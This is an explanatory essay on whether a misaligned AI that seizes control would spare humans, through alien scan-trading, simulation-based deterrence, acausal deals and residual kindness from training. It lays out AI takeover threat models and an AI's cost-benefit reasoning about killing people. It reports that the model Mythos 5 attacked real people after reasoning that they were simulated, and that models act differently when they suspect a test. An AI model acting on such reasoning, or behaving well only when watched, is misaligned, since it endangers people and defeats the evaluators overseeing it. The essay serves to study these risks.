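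The empty sky is weaker evidence against other civilizations than it seems. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, uses the self-indication assumption to calculate the chance that at least one expanding civilization is visible from Earth, and gets 1 − v³/c³, where v is its expansion speed and c is the speed of light. That is 88% at half lightspeed but only 27% at nine-tenths, so seeing nothing is unsurprising if expansion is fast. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible. An infrared survey found no obvious galaxy dominated by a civilization's waste heat, but this is evidence only against civilizations that emit a lot of it. If expansion is hard to see, astronomers can't infer its speed from an empty sky, so there could be neighbours that expand more slowly.

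A well-maintained file would change little over a wait of 500 million years, but a living population would pass through some 20 million generations and might no longer be recognizably human when the buyer arrived. The wait also rules out any AI that is even slightly impatient. An AI that discounted future payments by a millionth of a percent per year would value one 500 million years away at less than 1% of its full amount.

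### An illustrative sale

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI estimates a 40% chance of ever meeting another civilization and a 5% chance that this civilization would buy human scans, and that the buyer would trade 20 galaxies for a complete set. The chance of a sale is then 2%. Storing the scans takes almost no resources, so the AI's main loss comes from the delay while it scans people. It would lose about a quarter of a galaxy by scanning everyone and about 0.00003 of a galaxy by scanning a million people.

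A compassionate buyer might pay for each person scanned, since each scan lets it bring someone back. A curious buyer might pay 18 galaxies for scans of a million well-chosen people and only two more for scans of everyone else.

| Buyer | Whom the AI scans | Expected payment, in galaxies | Loss from delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compassionate | Everyone | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Compassionate | A million people | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 |
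| Curious | Everyone | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Curious | A million people | 0.36 | 0.00003 | 0.36 |

The AI's beliefs about alien motives could determine the fate of nearly all of humanity. It would scan everyone if it expected aliens to be compassionate, but if it expected them only to be curious, it would scan a sample and let the rest die permanently.

The result also depends heavily on how much a buyer would offer. Twenty galaxies would be one part in 50,000 of a million-galaxy territory. A buyer that would give up only a billionth of that territory would offer a thousandth of a galaxy, too little to make scanning everyone worthwhile.

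Neighbours would improve the deal for the AI in two ways. In three-dimensional space, each territory would border about a dozen others. If each neighbour independently had a 5% chance of buying, the chance of at least one sale after expansion would be about 46%. The AI would also lose less by waiting, because its neighbours would limit its territory anyway. If two frontiers approach each other at half lightspeed, a month's delay moves their eventual border by about a fiftieth of a light year. For a territory of a million galaxies, the loss would be less than a thousandth of a galaxy.

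A 2% chance of a sale might be enough reason for the AI to scan people, but those people would have a 98% chance of never waking up unless the AI had some other reason to run them. Greenblatt agrees that leaving an upload paused forever counts as a death, but he expects the AI to run some uploads if it has any motive at all, because running them takes so few resources.

### New people, low offers and forgeries

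The reader who gave trade with aliens only a 5–10% chance, in a comment on Redwood Research's site, doubts that ordinary kindness would lead aliens to trade for humans. A kind civilization could instead use its resources to create a trillion happy beings of its own. It would trade for humans only if it were sad about their absence in a way that no number of new beings could make up for.

The arithmetic supports this objection. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as Earth receives, so one such star could support more than 10¹⁹ people at Earth's present ratio of sunlight to population. A buyer that only counted happy lives would never give up a star for eight billion scans. To make that trade, it would have to value these particular people, as someone might pay more to restore an old cathedral than to build two new ones.

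In his 2023 comments to Soares, Greenblatt replies that common-sense morality does give special weight to people who already exist, so aliens might too. But he finds that view somewhat implausible and doubts that it survives reflection. He lists the chance that future civilizations will reject it among his reasons for expecting mass death. His case for compassionate buyers therefore depends on aliens holding a moral view that he doubts, even though they would have had far longer than humans to reflect on it.

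Even a buyer that cared about human minds might offer very little, because it would know that the AI had made and stored the scans long ago and would gain by accepting almost any offer. An AI that foresaw low offers might never make the scans. Competition among buyers would raise the offers, and so would a reputation for deleting scans when offers were too low, although deletion would be terrible for the people scanned.

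Another problem for the seller is that buyers can copy the scans. The AI could sell the same scans to every neighbour, but so could the first buyer, and competition would push the price toward zero. The AI might promise one buyer the only copy, but it couldn't prove that it had deleted its own. This matters most to compassionate buyers, who could rescue one copy of a person without knowing whether the AI was still running another or would sell the next one to somebody crueller. If the AI sold the same person to several buyers, some copies might have much better lives than others.

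Forgery is a more serious threat to the argument, because it could remove the need to scan anyone. One of Greenblatt's commenters points out that a plush toy can satisfy some people's wish for a pet, and suggests that an easily made imitation could satisfy a wish for humans. An AI with genomes, texts and plenty of computing power might invent eight billion people with consistent memories whenever it met a buyer. A buyer who couldn't tell them from real scans would have no reason to pay more for real ones.

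At the time of the takeover, the AI couldn't count on passing off forged human minds as real. Buyers might be older and more capable than the AI, and might have seen forgeries before. Scans of real people would therefore be safer to offer. How much safer depends on whether buyers could check them, since nearly all the evidence about humanity would come from the AI.

Another objection is that the scenario is too narrow, because other bidders may want other things and the AI has to weigh them all. Setting aside doubts about the reasoning itself, the commenter who mentioned the zookeepers would put the chance that trade saves people from something like death below 1%. Greenblatt replies that it would be strange if the winning bid were for something nearly as bad as killing people.

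The two are partly estimating different events. An AI could have good reason to keep some record of humanity to sell, because a scan would suit many possible buyers. It is much less likely to keep people alive and let them live as they choose, because it would have to expect a buyer to pay extra for that. Another commenter adds that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to an alien zoo. Under Greenblatt's definition of death, those people might still count as dead after the sale.

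## Simulations and deals without contact

To trade with aliens, the AI would have to meet a buyer, perhaps hundreds of millions of years after the takeover. Some writers argue that agents it will never meet could also give it reason to spare people. A civilization elsewhere might be running the AI in a simulation to see how it treats humans, or might advance the AI's goals on the condition that it spares them. These reasons would apply from the first day of the takeover. They could also favour living people over stored scans, depending on what the other civilization wants.

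### From a promise to an offer

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed on a mailing list a way to deter a future hostile AI. He publicly promised that if humanity ended up with a friendly AI instead, he would ask it to create a copy of the hostile AI that might have arisen, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. He would switch the copy off if it set out to destroy its simulated humanity, and let it finish its project if it held back. A real hostile AI that had read the promise online couldn't be sure whether it was the original or the copy, so it might hold back too. Nelson thought the chance of success was low but not zero.

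Turchin points out that the hostile AI might doubt that anyone would ever build a friendly AI, that Nelson would have access to it, or that it could reproduce the hostile one. Nelson also didn't know which promise would work best, so he made a second promise to ask the friendly AI which one he should have made in 2007, and then act as though he had made it. A later version, the Open Promise, limited the spending to about a hundred-thousandth of humanity's future resources.

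On his blog, which includes *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson mentions a similar puzzle that the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2004. Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. He can't tell which of the two he is. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, but is "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender in that position. He also listed, as one reason his own plan might fail, that people never seem to change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and other intelligent beings might not either.

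Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discusses the idea under the name "anthropic capture", in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. But even an AI that is sure it is in a simulation has no reason to spare anyone unless it can guess what the simulators want.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, fills this gap with a specific offer that relies more on reward than punishment and requires very little from the AI.

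### How the scheme works

Suppose some civilization solves alignment, meaning that it builds a superintelligent AI that shares its goals, and goes on to control a large part of the universe. It uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to be good enough to fool a young AI that can take over a planet but hasn't yet built anything much smarter than itself. If no computer simulation is good enough, the civilization could let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars.

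In some of the simulations, a misaligned AI takes over, and the civilization watches to see whether the AI follows what Matolcsi calls the approved behaviour. The AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. Before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm people and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.

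If the AI complies, the civilization reveals itself and gives the AI 10 planets in the real universe to use as it likes, as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If the AI harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, the civilization stops it and gives it at most a computer to run on.

A misaligned AI might take over Earth in base reality, the physical world that isn't running on anyone else's computer. It still couldn't rule out that it was in one of the simulations, so it would have a reason to follow the approved behaviour. Afterwards it could conquer the rest of the universe. The more it conquered, the surer it would be that its world was real, because nobody would bother to simulate so much, but by then the commitment would be part of its code.

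The AI must commit to sparing people before it can check whether its world is real, because an AI that could check first would spare them only in simulations. The scheme also assumes that a young AI can reliably bind its future self, which is a version of the alignment problem that its makers failed to solve. Matolcsi replies that the AI has to solve this problem anyway before it can safely build smarter successors, and that it can take as long as it needs.

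His list of prices shows what the AI would have reason to keep:

| What the AI does | Payment |
|---|---|
| Leaves humanity alone on Earth | 10 planets, less a deduction for people killed in the takeover |
| Permanently leaves some human population alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but runs their uploads in a virtual world | 2 planets, if the uploads are conscious in the way people are |
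| Leaves humanity alone and makes improvements that people accept | 20 planets |

An AI that wanted brain data for research, or to sell to curious aliens, would do best with a set of scans. In this deal, though, the simulators would not reward it for scans that nobody runs. Uploading people would also save it little time if Greenblatt is right that scanning everyone would delay the AI about as long as sheltering them. But the proposed rewards reflect one person's preferences, and the AI would have to guess whether its actual simulators had similar ones. Matolcsi thinks it could, because training teaches it to predict what people will reward.

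The deduction for deaths would probably save few lives during the takeover, when the AI could still lose everything. Matolcsi accepts that the AI might use weapons of mass destruction if they were the surest way to win.

### An AI that wants as much as possible

Let q be the probability that the AI is in a simulation whose owners pay for mercy, R the payment, and L what the AI loses by sparing people if its world is real. For an AI whose goal is linear in resources, so that twice as many planets are exactly twice as good, sparing people is better if

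q × R > (1 − q) × L.

With a reward of 10 planets and a loss of one planet, the AI should spare people if q is above 1/11, or about 9%.

The value of q depends on how many simulations there are. Let a be the share of civilizations like ours that solve alignment, and suppose each of them runs N simulations in which an AI takes over. For every 1 − a real takeovers there are then a × N simulated ones. If half of civilizations succeed and each runs two simulations, two-thirds of the AIs that seem to have conquered a planet are in simulations. Putting these quantities into the inequality gives

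a × N × R > (1 − a) × L.

N and R now appear only as a product, which is the total reward. A million simulations that offer 10 planets each give the AI the same incentive as one simulation that offers 10 million planets. Running more simulations can make the AI nearly certain that it is in one, but this doesn't strengthen its incentive unless the total reward also grows.

One planet is too low for L, because keeping people safe would also delay the AI's expansion. A year's delay would lose the AI about three galaxies, or a five-billionth of everything within reach, and 10 planets would not make up for that. Matolcsi answers that the payers could find out how much a simulated AI expects to lose and offer more. If the payers and the AI would control territories of about equal size, the payers have to offer a share of theirs greater than (1 − a)/a times the share that the AI loses. The table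 applies this to a year's delay, which might be enough to spare Earth, and to a month's delay, which might be enough to move people into shelters.

| Share of civilizations that solve alignment | Payment needed for a year's delay | Payment needed for a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 560 million | 1 part in 7 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 5,000 | 1 part in 60,000 |
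| 1 in 10 billion | Twice everything they have | A sixth of everything they have |

Matolcsi believes that enough people care about their families and friends to fund payments of up to about one part in ten million. Payments that large would make up for a year's delay if at least 1 civilization in 500 succeeded. In his worse case, where rival aliens are expanding toward the AI and each year of delay loses it a hundred-millionth of its resources, about 1 civilization in 11 would have to succeed.

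The scheme can therefore work even for an AI that values every planet equally and doesn't care about people at all, but only if success is fairly common among civilizations like ours. Nelson had foreseen the difficulty in 2012, when he wrote that cooperation would be impossible if the AI's goal was linear in resources and even small changes to its behaviour lost it more than humans could make up for.

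### An AI that only wants to survive

Some AIs might want only to keep existing, protect their reward signal, or finish one large but limited task. Such an AI gains little from an extra planet or galaxy but would give up a great deal to avoid being switched off. Matolcsi therefore asks it to do more than spare people. Ideally, it would build a successor that shares humanity's goals, require the successor to protect it, and hand over power. In a simulation, an AI that did this would be certain to survive. One that merely spared people would have a 50% chance of surviving, and one that harmed them would have at most a 25% chance.

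If the AI would survive in base reality whatever it did, its overall chances would be:

| Probability of being in such a simulation | Harm people | Spare people | Hand over power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.25% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 95% | 100% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |

Sparing people may carry some risk in base reality, since they could build a rival. If the AI puts the probability of being in a simulation at 1%, sparing them is the better choice only if it raises the AI's risk of destruction by less than about a quarter of a percentage point. At 10%, the limit is almost three points. An AI that already controls the planet could probably keep the added risk below these limits by watching people closely, though they would then have less freedom than the scheme is meant to give them.

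Handing over power is harder to justify, because the AI would have to trust its successor. At a 1% probability, handing over power would be better for the AI than harming people only if the successor was less than about 0.8% likely to turn on the AI. At 50%, the AI could accept a risk of up to 75%, which is 50 points more than it would run by simply sparing people.

An AI of this kind could also conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and let every copy survive. A young AI that expected its later self to do this would think it was most likely in one of those friendly simulations, where harming people is safe. Nelson listed this possibility in 2007, and Matolcsi admits that he doesn't know how to reason about it. He still expects the AI to spare people, because doing so takes few resources and helps the AI if humans are running the simulation. But the possibility of friendly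 simulations might be enough to dissuade the AI from handing over power.

### Deals without simulations

Humans and an AI can make the same bargain without simulating anyone. Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. Suppose humanity solves alignment in half of all possible histories and an AI that makes paperclips takes over in the rest. The humans who succeed could use 10 planets for paperclips if they predict that the AI, in the histories where it takes over, leaves Earth alone because it expects them to do this. The AI could spare Earth if it predicts that the humans make the paperclips on exactly that condition.

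Averaged over all histories, the AI gives up half a planet and gets five planets, while the humans give up five and save half of all Earths. Both gain because they value planets differently. To the AI, one planet is as good as any other, but most people would give up 10 empty planets in a distant galaxy to save everyone on this one. The condition for the deal is the same as before, except that the total payment replaces N × R.

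Sparing Earth in one history has no effect on any other, so an AI that follows causal decision theory, which counts only the consequences an action causes, would take the planet. Under other theories, an agent chooses the policy that turns out best when others can predict it, and an AI that followed one of these might accept the deal. A commenter on Matolcsi's post thought this trade was the core of his proposal and that simulating the AI millions of times was a distraction. Matolcsi agrees that simulations are unnecessary for an AI that follows such a theory, but he isn't confident that the first AI to take over will. An AI that counts only causal consequences could still respond to the simulations, because if it is in one, sparing people causes the payment. The payers might also have to run simulations to predict what the AI does.

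Evidential cooperation in large worlds needs even less contact, because nobody has to predict any particular partner. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Someone playing against an exact copy of herself can expect the copy to choose as she does, so she has reason to cooperate. In 1983, Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

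*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains how the reasoning extends to the whole universe. The universe is probably huge or infinite, with vast numbers of civilizations that can never affect one another. Some agents in them reason alike but want different things. If one of these agents gives some weight to the others' goals, this is evidence that the others are doing the same, and all of them can be better off by pursuing a mixture of everyone's goals.

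To apply this to a takeover, suppose an AI believes that a thousand similar agents exist in places it can never reach, and that each could easily make a hundredth of a galaxy's worth of paperclips. Sparing Earth would mean giving up three galaxies' worth. If its decision to spare Earth raises the share of those agents that it expects to make paperclips for it by 50 percentage points, it expects to gain five galaxies' worth and should spare Earth. It breaks even at 30 points, so if the share rises by only 10 points, for an expected gain of one galaxy's worth, it should not spare Earth.

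The outcome therefore depends heavily on how closely the AI's choices match those of other agents, and on what goals those agents have. If most of them are indifferent AIs, the AI could cooperate by making staples for one and gold obelisks for another. It would spare humans only if enough of the agents it wanted to cooperate with cared about species like ours. In acausal trade with successful humans, the partner at least wants Earth to survive.

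### Whether anyone could pay

Soares, in comments on Matolcsi's post, argues that the successful histories may be far too rare to compensate for the failures. He relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which random events split history into branches and every possible outcome occurs in some of them. Someone who thinks humanity has a 20% chance of solving alignment need not think that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start today. Similarly, an engineer might give a new bridge a 50% chance of standing because she isn't sure of her calculations, even though the bridge will either stand in nearly all branches or fall in nearly all of them.

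If humanity is nowhere near solving alignment, the survivors might need a long run of lucky accidents. Soares uses the example of 75 coincidences, each as likely as a coin landing heads. The survivors would then make up 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². With between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in reach, trading away everything they owned would get the losers at most about three stars. Soares chose 75 because it is roughly the point at which the survivors could no longer get them even one star, not as an estimate of humanity's chances.

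Matolcsi replies that the payers don't have to come from branches that split off today. They could come from a civilization that diverged from ours 200 years ago, or from any other civilization similar enough to make this kind of offer. A commenter added that Soares works on AI risk, so he presumably thinks his existence lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 10 billion. Whether he was born depended on a tiny accident decades ago. A single accident can therefore change the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

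Soares accepts that fifty years is enough for chance to produce a different population, and that some of those populations very likely succeed. But if only 1 in 10 billion succeed, those that do would need twice everything they have to make up for a year's delay. The argument shows that 2⁻⁷⁵ is far too pessimistic for branches that split off decades ago, but not that the successful populations have enough resources for the deal. For that, success has to be something like ten million times more common than 1 in 10 billion.

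Another of Soares's objections was that the survivors wouldn't know which AI to trade with. They never met the AI that killed everyone elsewhere, and it might have wanted paperclips, gold obelisks or anything else. They could imagine vastly more AIs than ever take over, so they might waste resources on AIs that never existed.

Matolcsi answers that the surviving humans only need to divide planets among the AIs' goals in proportion to each AI's chance of taking over. Suppose humanity avoids a takeover in half of all histories, and a thousand kinds of AI are equally likely to take over in the rest. The survivors spread 10 planets evenly over the thousand goals, so each goal gets a hundredth of a planet. The paperclip AI takes over in only one failed history in a thousand, so by sparing Earth it gives up a thousandth of a planet on average. It therefore gains ten times what it loses.

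Soares and Matolcsi argued about this at length until Matolcsi offered a bet, to be decided by judges. While they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that his argument was wrong. The deal depends on an AI being unable to tell whether it is real or one of the payers' simulated guesses. The payers could even use real cases, by watching other species in their territory until one builds a misaligned AI. AIs with unusual goals still risk being underpaid. If the payers think a goal is ten times rarer than it is, an AI with that goal gets a tenth of the intended payment.

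Soares also drew a different conclusion from the concession. He argues that a civilization that finds such an AI in its territory has no need to hide and test it, because it could buy the AI's makers from it. The scheme then becomes a sale to aliens, which he thinks is the likelier way for human minds to survive. Matolcsi replies that the simulations would still protect people if the AI discovered that no friendly buyers were within reach, because it would already have committed to sparing humans.

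### Whether anyone would want to pay

The survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, because people get more out of being together, so he doubts the survivors would give up resources to save others elsewhere. Total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible no matter whose it is, would also reject the deal, since 10 planets can hold more happy people than one. Survivors who miss the people of the lost histories could recreate them at home instead of giving an AI resources to spare them.

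Matolcsi thinks this proves too much. If future people could greatly reduce the chance that AI kills today's children by giving up a billionth of their resources, but would choose not to, then people who warn about the deaths of children should say so. He adds that future people don't all have to agree to the deal, because a small group with ordinary moral feelings could provide all the resources from its own share, unless the future doesn't allow for people who disagree.

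Matolcsi promised to honor the deal, if he lives to see such a future, because he expects his feelings to change. A million years after the danger has passed, he might decide that the deal isn't worth 10 good planets. A commenter replied that the promise has no force, since an adult ignores a childhood vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that the adult might well keep the vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that money loses value to people as they get richer, partly because they run out of good ways to use it, but that someone who wants as much happiness as possible never runs out.

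The deal can still work if the AI doubts the promise, but successful civilizations have to offer more. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that they will keep the promise, they have to offer twice as much, which is easy when the original amount is a few billionths of what they have. At a one-in-a-million chance, they would have to offer a few thousandths. They would be physically able to give that much, but it is far more than the one part in ten million that Matolcsi expects people to give. Matolcsi later softened his commitment after commenters warned that binding promises could be dangerous if others learned to exploit them. He suggested that he would go through with the scheme if it still had no serious downsides and the tradeoff looked about the same as in 2024.

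### Whether the AI would respond

Soares thinks the simulations themselves add nothing. An AI that cares about what happens in base reality can ask which policy leads to the most paperclips there, and a million copies that each control a fake planet don't change the answer. This agrees with the inequality, where the number of simulations matters only as part of the total offered to the AI. Matolcsi accepts this for such an AI, and says he would run many simulations only to influence AIs that reason less carefully.

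The copies matter more to an AI that cares about its own experiences or survival, but Soares expects this AI to treat the offer as a threat. In decision theory, a threat is a commitment to harm someone in order to change what they do, even though carrying it out leaves the threatener worse off. Others gain nothing by threatening an agent that never gives in. Nelson's plan to switch off disobedient copies looks very much like a threat, and he warned in 2012 that an AI might ignore it or retaliate.

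Whether Matolcsi's version is also a threat depends on what would have happened without the simulations. He argues that every simulated AI gains, since it would otherwise never have existed. This is convincing if the AI cares about how many of its copies survive. If it cares about the average copy, the simulations make it worse off, because without them the only copy would be the one in base reality, which is safe. An offer to make paperclips avoids this problem, since a paperclip AI loses nothing by refusing.

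The AI might also consider many possible simulators with conflicting wishes. Soares sees no particular reason why they would reward kindness to humans. He adds that AIs in other histories could make competing offers, such as two planets of paperclips in return for one planet of staples. Matolcsi replies that whoever simulates Earth at this point in its history probably originated on Earth, and that humans who solved alignment have at least as much reason to run such simulations as an AI that took over.

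Rival simulators matter only if they reward the AI for harming people. Suppose an AI sees a 30% chance that it is in a simulation that rewards mercy with 10 planets, a 10% chance that it is in one that rewards eliminating humans quickly with 10 planets, and a 60% chance that it is in base reality, where sparing people means forgoing Earth. On average, mercy gains it three planets and loses it 1.6, so mercy is still better. If the two kinds of simulation are equally likely, their rewards cancel out and the AI takes Earth.

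A commenter suggested that a victorious AI could create this kind of confusion on purpose, by running crude simulations that reassure its younger self that killing people is safe. Matolcsi answered that running the simulations is easy, but the AI would also have to offer more than humanity does. An AI that values resources linearly wouldn't do that, because it would have to give up more than the one planet it wanted to gain, whereas humans would happily give up more than a planet to save Earth.

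An AI could also dismiss the argument and take Earth anyway. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with so little interest in abstract reasoning would struggle to take over, but he notes that some people are very shrewd in politics but would never act on a simulation argument.

### What present models do when they suspect a test

Current AI systems often suspect that their situation isn't real. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

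The suspicion can also affect what a model does. Anthropic checked transcripts of its own tests with tools that read a model's internal states. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

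Suspecting a test is only the first step in the argument for sparing humanity. Companies constantly test AIs, so the model has good evidence that such tests happen, and it might expect ordinary consequences such as retraining. To accept Matolcsi's argument, it would have to believe that a future civilization may be simulating its whole world, that this civilization rewards mercy, and that the reward is worth more than Earth. It would then have to commit to sparing humanity while still unsure whether it was in a simulation, because a model that behaves well only while it suspects a test would become dangerous once it was sure that nobody was testing it.

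Suspecting that it is in a simulation can even make a model more willing to do harm. During a UK AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted a software supply chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulated copies of the original test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

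Mythos 5 treated the idea of a simulation as permission to attack, reasoning that simulated victims don't count. Nelson and Matolcsi need an AI to conclude instead that it should spare even simulated people, because someone may be watching. Under Anthropic's written guidance, which cheema quotes, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and act as if the consequences may be real.

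## Small preferences for humans left over from training

An AI could reject every argument about research, buyers and simulators and still spare people because training had left it with a slight preference for doing so. That preference would affect almost none of its decisions, so the AI would be indifferent in practice. But if sparing people took only a billionth of its resources, even a very weak preference might be enough.

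### How a slight preference could arise

A modern AI develops its goals through training rather than having them written in by developers. Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human text. Much of that text shows people caring about one another, and the model has to represent that concern in some form to predict what they will say next. Developers then reward the model for answers that people, or automated graders standing in for them, rate highly, which favours helpful and considerate answers. Further training on tasks such as programming rewards success, which may teach the model to seek power. Each stage could leave preferences of its own, so the AI might end up with a mixture in which human welfare counts for very little but more than nothing.

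Christiano thinks most minds formed by a process as messy as training would care about people at least slightly, whether positively or negatively. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI won't care at all. The preference could be bad for people if, for example, an AI disliked humans or wanted to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Because an AI would gain so little from people's resources, Christiano expects even tiny preferences to decide what happens to people.

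Part of his argument depends on how many preferences an AI has. Suppose an AI ends up with 1,000 preferences of equal weight, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of involving care for the people around it. If the preferences are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That single preference would have a thousandth of the total weight, a million times more than a billionth. But if all 1,000 come from ten independent sources, the chance falls to about 1%. The probabilities are invented, but they show that the argument requires the preferences to be unrelated as well as numerous.

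Christiano also points to humans, the only intelligent species observed so far. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. He interprets Soares and Yudkowsky as giving about a 90% chance that an AI would care less than a trillionth as much about people as about everything else. That would be at least a million times less than he thinks humans care about weaker creatures, and he sees no reason to be so confident that the difference is that large.

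Yudkowsky argues, in Christiano's summary, that human kindness depends on many accidents of history. Our ancestors had to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of who owed what, lived among allies, used empathy to predict one another, and developed religions. Christiano replies that such a list makes kindness look less unusual. If ten independent influences add up to make a species kind, their average varies only about a third as much as a single influence would, so humans are less likely to be an extreme case. AIs will have their own influences, such as imitating kind people and earning rewards for seeming kind. This is a good answer to the claim that kindness needs a rare coincidence, but it assumes that the influences on AIs push in the same direction.

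Christiano takes one difference between humans and AIs more seriously than others. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, and then had little time to remove it. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so they could remove any kindness that lowered its scores. Christiano thinks this would happen only if kindness were a real disadvantage during training, and a concern that affects one decision in a billion would rarely be a disadvantage.

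### Wanting humans to exist and refusing to harm them

An AI's preference about people might protect those now alive, or the AI might be able to satisfy it just as well without them. Christiano illustrates the difference with cows. Someone who merely likes how cows look might be happier with specially designed cow-shaped objects, while someone who cares about the cows themselves tries to find out what they want and avoids doing things they would hate. When Christiano says AIs may be slightly kind, he means the second kind of concern.

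| What training leaves in the AI | What would satisfy it | Are people now alive safe? |
|---|---|---|
| A wish for humans to exist | A few humans grown from stored genomes | No |
| A wish for human approval | Anything the AI counts as human that approves of it | No |
| A rule against killing people | Any plan in which the AI kills nobody | From direct killing, but perhaps not from side effects |
| A wish for existing people to get what they want | Depends on how the AI interprets what they want | Probably, if it asks them |

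A rule against killing people could protect humans better than a wish for them to exist, because the AI could follow the rule even if it saw a better use for their atoms. Similarly, a person can refuse to kill a stranger for his organs without calculating that the stranger will do more good than the five patients who could use them. Human writing is full of such rules, and developers reward models for refusing to help with violence, so training might well leave a similar rule in an AI.

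An AI could follow a rule against killing and still bring about a world without people. One participant in the debate points out that humans have wiped out whole species as a side effect of farming and building. Similarly, an AI that never attacked anyone could put its factories wherever they were most useful, without protecting people from changes in the climate. It could also let people live in comfort but stop them from having children. To protect humanity, a rule would have to cover foreseeable side effects and apply to any successors the AI built.

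Greenblatt, who expects that humans would spare aliens if this took few resources, thinks that respecting the preferences of existing agents is fairly natural. A commenter replied with the harder case of a planet of conscious beings who believe they are morally required to build a superintelligence that will turn everyone, including their children, into paperclips. The commenter expects many humans to demand that these beings be stopped by force. The example shows that humans limit their respect for others' wishes, but it is weaker evidence that they would destroy harmless aliens for a tiny gain, since the people demanding intervention would want to save the children.

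### Why caring slightly may be as hard as caring fully

Soares writes that making an AI still care about humans a tiny bit, once it is fully capable and has reflected on its goals, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He thinks the difficulty is in giving the AI the right kind of concern. Developers who knew how to do that could presumably make the concern as strong as they liked.

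In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that an AI which behaves well 95% of the time has 95% of human values. They imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except a liking for novelty. It might find the best possible day and make everyone repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, but use it to show that an AI with most human values could still create a terrible future. An AI that lacks one human value differs from an AI that has them all but gives them little weight.

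Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that an AI picks up millions of weak preferences, including one for "free people getting what they want", and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. That preference could be interpreted in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They present these as examples of how much could go wrong and expect the real outcome to be stranger.

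An AI that wanted to preserve humans might still edit out music or loneliness because of its other preferences.

Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that evolution selected for reproductive success and kindness merely tended to go along with it, so something like kindness could probably have developed in more than one way. The human version has many particular details, and if those details were different in a very different mind, people might not recognize the result as kindness.

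In his exchange with Christiano, Soares doubts that even humans have the kind of concern that would be needed. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want. But if the same $5 could lead the fish to grow into beings who understood friendship, he would rather spend it on that, even though the fish might not want it.

Christiano replies that when ordinary people want to help a creature and find that it hates the proposed help, they try something else. They don't need a theory of its deepest values to notice that it doesn't want to die. Soares answers that human preferences are inconsistent, so humans might agree to each step in a long series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start.

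Christiano has the stronger argument about survival. If an AI asked people whether they wanted to be killed, nearly all of them would clearly say no. Soares's worry applies more to what would happen to the survivors over thousands of years. During the exchange, he moved slightly towards Christiano's view, allowing that concern for existing agents might arise in at least 1 in 1,000 cases. He also came to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

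Another participant doubts that concern for existing people would survive reflection, and compares it to ancient people's concern for the spirits that make plants grow. Someone in the distant past might have expected future humans to set aside at least a little for these spirits, but people today give them nothing because they no longer believe in them. Concepts such as "existing", "agent" and "preference" might seem just as confused to a superintelligence. Greenblatt replies that, if this were true of minds in general, humans who thought for long enough would also choose to end humanity, which he finds implausible.

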